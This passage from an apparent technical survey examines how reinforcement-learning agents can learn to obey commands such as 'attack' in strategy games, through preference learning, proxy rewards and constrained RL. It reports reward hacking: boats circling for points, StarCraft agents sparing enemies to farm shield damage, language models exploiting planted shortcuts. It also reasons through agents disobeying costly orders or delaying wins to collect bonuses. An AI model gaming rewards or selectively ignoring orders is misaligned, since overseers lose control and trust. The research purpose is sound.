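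If the right bank really is worse, dropping it is good play. But the difference of 0.1 might only reflect a slightly longer walk that no player would care about, and the formula gives the same result in both cases.

The last column uses a measure from *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the exponential of the entropy across modes of successful behaviour. An even split between two modes gives 2, and a policy that always uses one mode gives 1. Collapse means that a few modes displace other valid ones. An agent that learns to stay out of the river doesn't count as collapsing, because the measure excludes failures.

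Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that training pushes towards collapse, even when the modes earn the same reward. In their simplified model, the push on each option is its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. Suppose a policy takes the left bank 50% of the time, the right bank 30% and goes into the river 20%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both banks have an advantage of 0.2. The push is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the left bank but only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for the right, so the left bank's lead grows just because the policy already chose it more often.

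The mechanism is real, but Sinha and colleagues overstate it when they call collapse inevitable regardless of the entropy bonus. In this example, the push fades as the agent stops choosing the river, because both banks then earn roughly the average. The exp(*R*/*T*) formula also implies that the best policy under an entropy bonus splits evenly between modes with equal rewards. Still, their experiments suggest that the bonuses used in practice can be too weak. In a two-dimensional grid with several equally good regions, a standard algorithm with an entropy bonus put most of its probability on one of them.

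Their remedy is to divide each reward by the estimated probability of its outcome, so that rare successes carry more weight. Each outcome's probability then settles in proportion to its reward. In the two-dimensional grid, this reduced the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003, although the gain was much smaller in four dimensions. The remedy has two drawbacks for "attack". If going to the river earned a reward of 0.1 instead of 0, the army would go there in 5% of attacks. The algorithm also has to count how often each outcome occurs, so someone must decide which attacks to treat as the same outcome.

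An explicit test for "attack" would probably be pass-or-fail, and rewards of this kind can also reduce the variety of an agent's behaviour. Designers often add a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, partly to preserve its variety, but *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a weak penalty may fail to do this. The ideal policy would keep the initial mix of valid behaviours and drop the invalid ones, but the network may be unable to represent that mix exactly. A policy that repeats a single valid behaviour is easier to reach and passes every time, so training tends to drift towards it.

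### Judges who mean different things

If nobody can write the reward, a model can learn one from people's choices between pairs of attacks. The method runs into trouble when the people judging have different kinds of attack in mind.

Suppose half the judges think a proper attack goes up the left bank and rank the options left, river, right, because the river is at least closer to the left bank. The other half rank them right, river, left. In every pairwise comparison, each option gets 50% of the votes. The usual way to fit a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring option *a* to option *b* is

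exp(*u*(*a*)) / (exp(*u*(*a*)) + exp(*u*(*b*))),

where *u* is the learned reward. A 50% vote means equal rewards, so all three options get the same score. Every judge has a clear favourite, and none of them chose the river, but the learned reward gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

If 60% of the judges favour the left, then left beats river, river beats right, and left beats right, each with 60% of the votes. The fitted rewards are about 0.27 for left, 0 for the river and −0.27 for right. An agent that maximises this reward always goes left. The reward also ranks the river above the right bank, which was the first choice of 40% of the judges.

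These results depend on the judges placing the river second. If they all understood that the army can't cross it, they would rank it last. The river would then lose every comparison and the two banks would tie for first, which is what the designer wants. So disagreement about the best mode is harmless as long as the judges agree on what is bad.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give a general account of this problem in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's answer but isn't an input to the reward model, such as which bank the judge has in mind. They prove that, with enough data and evenly sampled pairs, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks options by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an option wins. In the 60/40 example, the shares are 60% for left, 50% for the river and 40% for right.

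Collecting more comparisons can't solve this. Suppose the judges are split evenly, and each gives 10 points to their favourite bank, 1 to the river and 0 to the other bank. Each bank then averages 5 points and the river averages 1. If they gave the river 9 points instead, it would average 9 and become the best compromise. Both sets of scores produce the same rankings and therefore the same comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the order of the average scores from comparisons alone.

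One proposal is for the model to predict a range of scores for each option instead of a single number, so that a wide range indicates disagreement. In a test on comparisons of chatbot answers, half the data rated helpfulness and the other half harmlessness, and the model didn't know which was which. It could explain 0.53 of the variation from the answers on the mixed data, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 on the separate halves. The lower figure for the mixed data showed that the method had detected the hidden split.

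Siththaranjan and colleagues also suggest being cautious about options whose scores vary widely. A cautious version of the model rated a harmful answer above a safe one in 13.4% of cases, compared with 25.1% under standard fitting. Caution could backfire for "attack", though. With scores of 10, 1 and 0, the worst score is 0 for each bank and 1 for the river, so a cautious agent would enter the river.

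Another option is to learn several reward functions. Myers and colleagues assume that each answer comes from one of *M* reward functions, and they estimate both the functions and how often each applies. Pairwise comparisons aren't always enough for this. In the evenly split example, judges who answered at random would also split 50–50 on every pair. Full rankings distinguish the two cases, because random judges would sometimes put the river first and the real judges never do. A general guarantee for two reward functions requires each judge to rank six options at a time.

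Myers and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated lunar lander and on a robot that puts a banana on one of three shelves. With two kinds of simulated judges, the error of a model with two rewards fell as it received more rankings, while a model with one reward didn't improve. In a study with 24 people, the instruction was sometimes to land softly and sometimes to stay in the air as long as possible, and the algorithm wasn't told which. When the algorithm chose informative questions, it did as well with 9 or 10 rankings as it did with 15 from random questions.

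The designer must set the number of reward functions in advance, although Myers and colleagues suggest trying several values. Even if the agent had a perfect reward function for each of the two banks, it would still have to choose between the two when a player types "attack".

### Labelling the modes

If the demonstrations are labelled by mode, the learner doesn't have to discover the modes itself. Fei, Wang and colleagues tried this in an earlier version of MiniRTS with *Triple-GAIL* (2020). Their method extends generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations. They gave the policy a skill label as an extra input and trained a third network, the selector, to choose the label during play.

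The game had two built-in opponents. One defended until it had five tanks and then counterattacked, while the other harassed the player early with long-range tanks. Fei and colleagues wrote a set of scripted instructions to beat each opponent and used the resulting games as demonstrations, so they knew the correct label for every game.

| Player | Win rate against the defensive opponent | Win rate against the harassing opponent |
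|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 42.7% | 31.5% |
| GAIL | 60.4% | 52.4% |
| Triple-GAIL, labels from the selector | 73.9% | 68.3% |
| Triple-GAIL, true labels | 78.9% | 76.3% |
| Script written for this opponent | 95.2% | 90.6% |
| Script written for the other opponent | 38.2% | 54.3% |

In the last two rows, each script did well against its own opponent but much worse against the other, so mixing up the modes hurts performance. Triple-GAIL made up much of the difference, and true labels improved results further, especially against the harassing opponent.

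This was an easier problem than following human commands. There were only two modes, both came from scripts, and the labels were correct by construction. The agent also chose its own label to suit the opponent instead of taking orders from a person. A command could replace the label, but "attack" could mean attacking on either bank of the river, so the player would have to specify which one, either by typing "attack on the left" or through a separate style setting.

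## What do agents learn when the reward is only a stand-in for the command?

Without an exact test for "attack", a designer may settle for a proxy reward, such as the damage the army deals. Almost any simple measure of "attack" is misspecified, because it ranks some ways of playing differently from how the designer would. This may do no harm, since the agent may never discover the behaviour that the proxy overrates. Reward hacking begins when the agent does discover that behaviour and training reinforces it.

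An agent can also play badly because it plans poorly. *Deceptive Games* (Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) introduces games with misleading rewards. In one of them, killing three hostages earns 6 points immediately. Rescuing them earns only 3, but it lets the player defeat an enemy worth 14. An agent that kills the hostages does badly even on the game's own score, so its fault is short-sighted planning rather than reward hacking.

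### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of misspecification. The examples for "attack" in this table are invented.

| Kind | What is wrong | Example for "attack" |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The proxy counts the right things in the wrong proportions | The penalty for the army's own losses is too small, so the agent trades ten cavalry for one peasant |
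| Ontological | The proxy uses the wrong quantity to capture the concept | The reward is for being close to the enemy's town hall, so the army walks there and stands still |
| Scope | The proxy measures over too small an area or too short a time | Only damage in the first 20 steps counts, so the agent hits whatever is nearest and never begins a siege |

Pan and colleagues wrote nine misspecified proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, mostly varying the size of the neural network, and then scored them on the true reward. The true reward fell for five of the proxies, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly, as larger networks switched to a different kind of behaviour.

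In one traffic task, the goal was short journeys, but the proxy reward was average speed. Agents with small networks let their car merge onto the highway. Agents with larger networks stopped it on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. This kept the average speed high, but the stopped car made no progress on its journey. A proxy that works for a weak agent may therefore fail for a stronger one.

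The true reward fell for three of the four ontological proxies (those that measure something other than the intended concept), one of the four misweighted proxies, and the only proxy with the wrong scope. Nine hand-made cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is discouraging for the command "attack", because a designer who can't define the concept is quite likely to measure the wrong thing.

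Some proxies turned out fine. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks also did better on the real score. (A few agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it was perfectly safe.)

### Twenty attacks or one win

μRTS is a small real-time strategy game with workers, barracks and combat units, much like MiniRTS. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *Action Guidance*, trained agents to beat a μRTS opponent that acts mostly at random. The match result alone gave the agents little to learn from, so they also tried a shaped reward, which pays for useful steps along the way:

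| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 |
| Each valid attack action | +1 |
| Producing a combat unit | +7 |
| Producing a worker | +1 |
| Harvesting a resource, or returning it to base | +1 each |
| Constructing a building | +0.2 |
| Moving closer to the enemy base | +0.2 per unit of distance |

If we count only the rewards for winning and attacking, and ignore discounting, an agent that wins after 4 attack actions earns 5 + 4 = 9, while one that takes 20 attack actions without winning earns 20. A single combat unit also earns more reward than a win.

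This follows from arithmetic, and Huang and Ontañón do not report agents that attacked repeatedly for the sake of attacking. Agents trained on the shaped reward learned many sensible things, such as building barracks and attacking enemy units, but did not learn to finish the game. In a typical recorded game, the agent had still not won at time step 6,000, while an agent trained with their method, action guidance, was about to win at step 440.

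Action guidance trains two agents on the same games. The auxiliary agent learns from the shaped reward, and the main agent learns only from the true reward, which is rarely given. At first the auxiliary agent chooses 95% of the actions, which helps the main agent come across its first wins. In most versions this share then falls to zero.

Huang and Ontañón also tested the method on two easier tasks, issuing valid attack actions and producing combat units. The table shows the average true reward over ten runs.

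| Training | Attack actions | Combat units | Match result (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward only | 3.30 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Shaped reward | 10.00 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Action guidance, best version for matches | 11.00 | 6.96 | 0.52 |

The gain in matches is large but unreliable. Results varied a lot between runs, and versions that withdrew the guidance sooner did no better than training on the true reward alone.

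*Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021) gave more weight to the result, with +10 for a win, −10 for a loss and +4 for producing a combat unit. The agent still earned +1 for an attack action, and received it before the attack landed. In almost all the experiments, runs that differed only in their random seed earned similar shaped reward but could have drastically different win-loss records.

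Huang and colleagues saw the same thing when they compared two ways of controlling the units. One earned much more shaped reward because its agents built more barracks, produced more combat units and gathered resources better, yet it won about as often as the other. They could tell which agents played well only because they recorded wins as well as shaped reward, and they used the wins to pick the best runs.

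### Exploits in other games

In a well-known case of reward hacking from 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant a good race. But the game gives points for hitting targets, and the agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more than human players on average.

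*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells this story alongside researchers' accounts of similar cases in their own work. In one account that is directly relevant to "attack", Mikayel Samvelyan describes how he and his colleagues trained teams of agents to fight small battles in StarCraft II, rewarding them for damage to the enemy's health or shields. The shields of one race, the Protoss, recover over time, and agents facing Protoss units learned to let the shields recover and then hit them again instead of killing the units when they could. These agents would have scored exceptionally well if obedience to "attack" had been measured by damage.

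In the dungeon game NetHack, a reasonable score can favour the wrong part of the task. The aim is to retrieve an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface, but the score also rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends a level. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters there.

Even a correct reward can fail if the game has a loophole. In early experiments with the same StarCraft II battles, Jakob Foerster and his colleagues used no shaped reward, and the agents' results steadily improved. But the agents had learned to leave the area in which they controlled their units. StarCraft's built-in program then took over and fought competently for them.

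Such stories can't show how common reward hacking is, because people remember and retell the surprising cases. Two studies from 2026 measured it in games played by language models.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in 21 text games, such as a hidden file containing the answer. The 12 models tested took a shortcut in 17.2% of runs on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 8.5% to 28.5%. In further tests on a few of the games, most models cheated more when the game was harder, and forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it. These figures measure how often models use a planted loophole, not how often a hand-written reward goes wrong.

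Çağatan and Zhao (2026) come closer to that question in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They trained language models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on Boat Race, a grid game in which the agent should complete laps of a track. The agent receives a visible reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while a hidden score measures its actual progress round the track. After training on the visible reward, both models earned about 22 on it but scored near 0 on the hidden measure, because they stepped back and forth over a single arrow. The models had shown no such gap before training.

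A larger model that completed laps without this training earned 24 on the visible reward and 48 on the hidden score. So the visible reward was almost the same for racing and for shuffling back and forth. A small entropy bonus changed nothing in Boat Race, and a large one made the models' output incoherent.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give an exact condition. Let *J*(π) be the expected return of policy π on the true reward, and let *J*ₚ(π) be its expected return on the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

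*J*ₚ(π) < *J*ₚ(π′) and *J*(π) > *J*(π′).

Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards can almost never be unhackable if the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random. They are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same value and so leaves the agent nothing to learn from.

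An invented example shows why the condition is so strict.

| Response to "attack" | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Kill all three swordmen | 10 | 10 |
| Kill one swordman and withdraw | 6 | 4 |
| Stand idle | 0 | 0 |

The proxy and the true reward rank the three responses in the same order. But suppose the agent tosses a coin at the start and either kills all three swordmen or stands idle. It averages 5 on both rewards. Killing one swordman earns 4 on the proxy and 6 on the true reward, so the coin toss is the better choice only on the proxy. The designer therefore has to get the differences in reward between the responses right, as well as their order.

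The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness. But if the agent can choose from only a finite list of policies, there is always a useful proxy that is safe even though it doesn't rank them exactly as the true reward does. The proxy in the table, for example, is safe if the agent must pick one of the three responses and can't mix them.

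The theorem shows only that a harmful switch between policies exists, and training may never make that switch. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) offer a looser definition that starts from a base policy, meaning some existing way of behaving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters, even if the two rewards disagree wildly elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy did, so an agent that merely fails to improve is not hacking.

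This fits "attack" rather well. The natural base policy is a copy of the human executors in the MiniRTS records. When people carry out "attack", heavy damage probably tends to go with a good attack. Damage becomes a poor measure when training takes the agent into situations people rarely produce, such as an army sparing its enemies so that it can hit them again.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the true reward improves over the base policy. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

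true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)),

where *r* is the correlation and χ² measures how far the situations and actions of the new policy depart from those of the base policy. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the formula gives −0.25, so the agent may have become worse.

The practical advice is to penalise the agent for straying from the base policy. In all five test environments, training on the proxy alone gave a worse true reward than the base policy, while training with a suitable penalty gave a better one. In a simulation of insulin treatment, for example, the proxy prioritised saving money on insulin. The true reward, in thousands, was −73 for the base policy, −599 after training on the proxy alone, and −48 with the best penalty.

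That penalty applied to the situations the agent reached as well as its actions. Penalising only changes in the probability of each action gave no improvement over the base policy in this simulation, because small changes at every step can add up to a very different outcome. The same could happen in MiniRTS, where small departures from human play at each step may lead an army somewhere no human would have taken it.

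### Nothing to check the command against

In nearly all of these cases, the researchers could check the proxy against a measure of what they wanted, such as whether the boat had finished the race, how many games the μRTS agent had won, or whether the Boat Race agent had completed laps. "Attack" has no such agreed measure. A designer can test a game score by running a thousand games and counting wins, but to test a reward for "attack" she has to ask people to watch the games, and they may disagree about what they saw.

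Skalse and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the proxy and the true reward rise together until the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising. When the true goal is a command, the designer would see only the proxy reward, which would still be going up.

The remedies also depend on a true reward. Action guidance needs one for the main agent, even if it is rare, but no event in the game shows that "attack" has been obeyed. Laidlaw and colleagues' formula contains the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, which nobody can calculate without some measure of the true reward. People's ratings could supply an estimate, but its accuracy would then depend on the ratings.

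Adding an obedience bonus to the game reward creates a further problem. Suppose that obeying a mistaken "retreat" command cuts the chance of winning from 90% to 50%. In MiniRTS, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the expected game reward falls from 0.8 to 0. The bonus must therefore be worth more than 0.8, or training will favour disobedience.

But people send about 14 commands per game. If obeying each one earns 0.8, the bonuses add up to about 11, while turning a loss into a win adds only 2. The agent could also earn more by delaying a win it was sure of. A delay of 100 steps would bring about nine more commands, worth roughly 7, and the agent would lose only about 0.1 to discounting. This too is only a calculation, but it shows that even a perfect test of obedience could produce reward hacking if the designer just added it to the score.

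### Guidance that leaves the goal alone

Designers keep using proxies because agents often learn almost nothing from the true reward. In Huang and Ontañón's combat-unit task, agents trained on the true reward alone produced practically no units, while those trained on the shaped reward produced nearly ten. Retrieving the amulet in NetHack is so rare that an agent rewarded only for that has nothing to learn from. Although flawed, the shaped reward in *Gym-μRTS* helped produce an agent that won 91% of its games against 13 other programs, including the winner of the 2020 μRTS competition.

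Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* how to add guidance without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives the extra reward

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Suppose the potential is 0 when the army is at home and 5 when it is near the enemy's base. The agent gains reward when the army advances and loses the same amount, after discounting, when it goes back, so it can't profit from marching the army back and forth. Over a whole game, the intermediate terms cancel. If the potential is 0 at the end, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(*s*₀), where Φ is the potential and *s*₀ is the starting state. This total is the same for every policy, so the extra rewards don't change which policy is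 best.

Huang and Ontañón's reward for moving closer to the enemy base nearly has this form, since the agent loses the reward when its nearest unit moves away. Their reward for attack actions does not, because the agent gains a point for each attack and never loses it. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of shaping to rewards without this form. They also prove that no other kind of added reward is certain to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

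This guarantee is useful for winning but not for obedience. Suppose the designer includes the command in the state and, after "retreat", gives a higher potential to positions where the army has pulled back. The extra rewards still add up to the same total for every policy, so the best policy is still the one that wins most often. An agent following that policy will keep fighting when the commander orders a needless retreat. Potential-based shaping may help an agent learn to retreat when retreating is wise, but to make it obey a mistaken order, the designer has to change which policy is best.

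## Can "attack" be defined by a measurable test and imposed as a constraint?

The designer can make obedience part of the best policy in two ways. She can add a bonus to the game reward when the agent obeys, or she can require a minimum level of obedience and let the agent maximise the game reward while meeting it. Both need a test of obedience, and we assume for now that she has one she trusts.

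### Why the right bonus keeps changing

A bonus for obeying a command has to exceed the expected game reward the agent gives up by obeying. Suppose attacking from some position wins 90% of games and retreating wins 60%. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, obeying "retreat" lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.6, so the bonus has to be greater than 0.6.

That figure holds for one command in one position. If the commander types "defend" and defending wins 85% of games, a bonus above 0.1 is enough. If one more attack would almost certainly win and a retreat would almost certainly lose, the bonus for retreating has to be close to 2. The designer knows none of these win rates before training, and they change as the agent improves.

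She could secure obedience in every position by setting the bonus above 2, but then a one-percentage-point gain on the obedience test would be worth at least as much to the agent as a one-percentage-point gain in win rate. The agent would give up wins to gain the last few points of measured obedience, and exploiting any flaw in the test would bring it a large reward.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, showed that penalties become harder to tune by hand as rules are added. Their agent had to reach a goal in an arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. They subtracted a penalty from the reward for each violation, tried seven sizes for each penalty, and trained one agent for every combination. With the marker rule alone, many settings worked.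 With the marker and lava rules, 2 of 49 agents obeyed both and still navigated well. With all three rules, none of the 343 agents did.

### Letting training set the bonus

Constrained reinforcement learning starts from the level of obedience instead of the size of the bonus. Let *J*(π) be the expected game return of policy π, and let ρ(π) be the share of commands it obeys. The designer states the problem as

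maximise *J*(π) subject to ρ(π) ≥ 0.8.

A common way to solve it is to combine both parts into one formula, called the Lagrangian:

*L*(π, λ) = *J*(π) + λ(ρ(π) − 0.8).

The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier. It acts as the bonus for obeying, but the training algorithm adjusts it by repeating three steps:

1. The agent plays a batch of games, and the program counts how often it obeyed.
2. The program changes λ to λ + η(0.8 − ρ), where η is a small step size, and never lets it fall below 0. The multiplier therefore rises when obedience is under target and falls when it is over.
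3. The agent trains on the game reward plus λ times its obedience.

In the "retreat" position above, suppose λ starts at 0 and η is 0.1. At first the agent never retreats, so λ rises by 0.08 each round. After eight rounds λ reaches 0.64, which is more than the 0.6 the agent loses by retreating, so the agent switches to retreating every time. Obedience is now above the 80% target, so λ falls by 0.02 a round until it drops below 0.6 and the agent stops retreating. Without anyone having to work out the 0.6 figure, the process settles into a cycle of four rounds of obeying and one of disobeying, which averages 80% obedience.

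Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue for constraints in *Position* because a fixed penalty coefficient sets a trade-off, not a level. In one of their tests, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 did. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable coefficient, that a penalty suits a soft preference better, and that a model can meet a constraint in training but violate it on new data.

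The cycle in the "retreat" example shows a weakness of the multiplier method. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and otherwise stay in the corridor between them. No fixed weighting of the three places reliably produces this behaviour, and the multiplier method keeps switching between policies instead of finding a single good one. The agent meets the requirement over the whole run, but the designer can't just stop training and keep the current policy. The paper proposes giving the policy the multipliers as an extra input and continuing to update them while the agent acts.

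A target rate also leaves the agent free to choose when to disobey. Suppose "retreat" comes up equally often in three kinds of position, where obeying lowers game reward by 0.1, 0.6 and 1.2. The agent can reach 80% with the least loss of reward by always obeying in the first two and obeying only 40% of the time in the third. It then ignores most of the orders that would reduce its reward the most, including the needless retreat that Xu and colleagues insist it should carry out. A separate target for each kind of position would prevent this, if the designer could list the kinds.

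### Ubisoft's target rates

Roy and Girgis developed their method at the games company Ubisoft, which had reason to want it because an agent trained on the fighting game *For Honor* had learned to run away so that it could ambush its opponent. The tactic worked against the game's built-in program, but the designer had not intended it.

The method called direct behaviour specification uses only tests with a yes-or-no answer at each step, such as "is the agent jumping?" The average of such a test is the share of steps on which the behaviour occurs, so the designer can state a limit in plain terms. In Ubisoft's example, the agent may jump on at most 10% of steps. If the behaviour were instead measured in arbitrary units, the designer would first have to train an agent without the constraint to see what values were normal.

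Roy and colleagues needed two additions to make the method stable. The first scales all the weights so that they add up to 1, which stops the multipliers from growing without limit. Before this change, when the agent was required never to touch the ground, which was impossible, the multiplier kept rising until the agent's performance collapsed. The second addition was needed because, under five constraints at once, the agent satisfied them all but never reached its goal. Roy and colleagues added a constraint that it reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and let that constraint's multiplier boost the main reward as well. The agent then satisfied all the constraints and completed the task. The method also worked with four constraints in a larger 3D world with buildings and uneven ground.

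This approach requires a program that can detect the behaviour, as Ubisoft points out. A jump is easy to detect. The rules also always apply, whereas a command applies only once the player types it. Roy and colleagues considered using language to specify behaviour, but they regard it as inherently ambiguous and prone to reward hacking.

### When one command spoils another

Commands that come and go also complicate learning. Many agents learn by estimating the value of each state, which is the return they can expect from there on. They update this estimate using the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. If a new command arrives between the two states, the update combines a reward given under the old command with a value that depends on the new one.

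In *Robust Instruction Compliance in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Marchesini and colleagues (2026) show that penalizing agents for disobeying an instruction can hurt their performance on the main task. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents received a large penalty for using the left cutting board after an instruction not to. They learned to avoid the board even when no instruction was in force, so they never finished the cooking task. In a box-pushing game, the researchers varied the penalty for ignoring "do not push any boxes" and how often the instruction was given. No combination they tried gave both high compliance and a high score on the main task.

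The MAVIC method replaces the next state's value under the new command with the value it would have had under the old one. Suppose the next state is worth 10 under the old command and −20 under a "retreat" command that has just arrived. The usual update uses −20, so the agent learns to avoid a good position, whereas MAVIC uses 10.

The table gives the score on the main task, measured without instructions, followed by the share of instructions the agents obeyed.

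| Training | Overcooked | Box pushing | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAVIC | 122, 99% | 288, 99% | 439, 93% |
| Usual updates | 4, 93% | 271, 5% | 359, 92% |
| One instruction context per episode | 104, 99% | 268, 6% | 454, 86% |
| No instructions at all | 152 | 290 | 474 |

MAVIC was the only method that did well on both measures in all three games, although its score in Overcooked was still a fifth lower than what agents reached without instructions.

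The cancellation may be too strong for a strategy game, because MAVIC trains the agent as if the current command would stay in force. A player who orders a retreat usually means to use the army again, so a good retreat leaves it ready for the next order. MAVIC makes command rewards safer to use, but someone still has to write a separate reward for each type of instruction. This is easy for "don't push the box", but MAVIC doesn't help with writing a reward for "attack".

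### Sixteen commands with a pass mark

Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, tried to define such commands directly. They worked in MicroRTS (also written μRTS), with an agent that follows one command from each of four slots at any time:

| Slot | Commands |
|---|---|
| Economy | STABILIZE, GROW, HOLD, DOUBLE_BARRACKS |
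| Army composition | LIGHT, HEAVY, RANGED and the three pairs of these |
| Military posture | OFFENSE, DEFENSE, SPLIT, FLANK |
| Workers | ECON_ONLY, HARASS |

This gives 16 commands and 192 combinations. A second program, the strategist, rather than a person, chooses a combination based on its observations of the opponent, and the executor moves the units. Whereas Xu and colleagues had constrained how far their policy could depart from human play, Leenders and colleagues used no human games and gave every command a success criterion, a deadline and a target success rate of 0.8.

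The criteria for HEAVY and OFFENSE show how differently the two commands translate into tests. A tick is the game's unit of time.

| | HEAVY | OFFENSE |
|---|---|---|
| Success | At least three new military units, of which at least 75% are heavy | The army is in "offensive mode" on at least half of the evaluable ticks |
| Failure | At least three new military units, of which more than 30% are of other types | None, but the command can time out |
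| Deadline | 700 to 800 ticks | 600 evaluable ticks |

HEAVY relies on a category that the game already has. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but nobody would dispute which units are heavy.

For OFFENSE, Leenders and colleagues had to invent the category. The program labels each military unit as offensive if it is near enemy targets and defensive if it is near its own buildings or workers. A unit about equally far from both, and at least five tiles from either, counts as idle. The army is in offensive mode if three conditions hold:

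- at least 40% of its units are not idle
- at least 55% are offensive
- at least as many are offensive as defensive

The 55% condition implies the other two, so they are redundant. A tick is evaluable if the army has at least one unit, and success requires at least 50 evaluable ticks.

The army is in defensive mode if at least 65% of its units are defensive, or if fewer than 40% are engaged. A mostly idle army therefore counts as defending, such as one with seven idle units, two near the enemy and one at home. An army crossing the middle of the map could get the same label. OFFENSE does not require fighting, so an army that stands beside the enemy's base without attacking anything would meet the test.

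### Meeting the target

Each command had its own multiplier, which started at 0.3 and could move between 0.05 and 1. After each batch of games, the program changed the multiplier by 0.01 times the gap between the target and a smoothed success rate, if at least five attempts at the command had ended in that batch. If a command stayed below target for a long time with its multiplier near the maximum and showed no progress, the program temporarily cut the multiplier to its minimum so that a command the agent wasn't learning couldn't dominate training.

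Success or failure at the deadline is a sparse signal, so the executor learned from more frequent rewards, such as 0.03 for each tick in offensive mode after OFFENSE. The multipliers set the weight of these rewards relative to the game reward. Leenders and colleagues put each stream of rewards on a common scale before adding the streams together. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) explain why this order matters in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, which extends the Ubisoft method to fine-tuning large models. If the program adds the streams first and then rescales the total, raising one multiplier also changes the relative weight of all the other streams.

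At the end of training, all sixteen success rates were between 0.75 and 1.00. The rate was 0.79 for OFFENSE and 0.75 for HEAVY, so the agent followed OFFENSE slightly better by the measure used in training.

The full system also won more games than an agent that Leenders and colleagues trained without commands, against the same opponents and for the same number of steps. Each agent then played 100 games against each of twelve opponents. The two strongest opponents that neither agent had met in training were obiBotKenobi and RAISocketAI. Excluding draws, the full system won 97% of its games against obiBotKenobi and 34% against RAISocketAI, compared with 55% and 1% for the agent without commands.

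These wins don't show that the strategist gave good orders and the agent carried them out. The strategist kept the posture slot on DEFENSE in all 1,200 games, so the results contain no information about OFFENSE. They also don't show that the agent obeyed DEFENSE. In a typical game against obiBotKenobi, the agent had at least two military units in the enemy's half by about tick 700, while the DEFENSE order was still in force. The program judges a posture order only once, within a single window, and doesn't check what the army does afterwards.

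Changing orders during the game didn't explain the wins either, since the executor did about as well when Leenders and colleagues gave it one fixed combination per opponent. The choice of units is a likelier explanation. Against obiBotKenobi, the agent without commands built a mostly ranged army, while the command-trained executor scored only 0.11 with a fixed RANGED order but 0.97 with LIGHT. Against another opponent, coacAI, the executor scored 1.00 with RANGED and 0.00 with HEAVY.

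Even the gain in wins is less certain than it looks from the statistics. Leenders and colleagues trained each agent only once, and another training run might have gone differently. They also played all of these games on a single map that both agents had seen in training.

### Same position, different order

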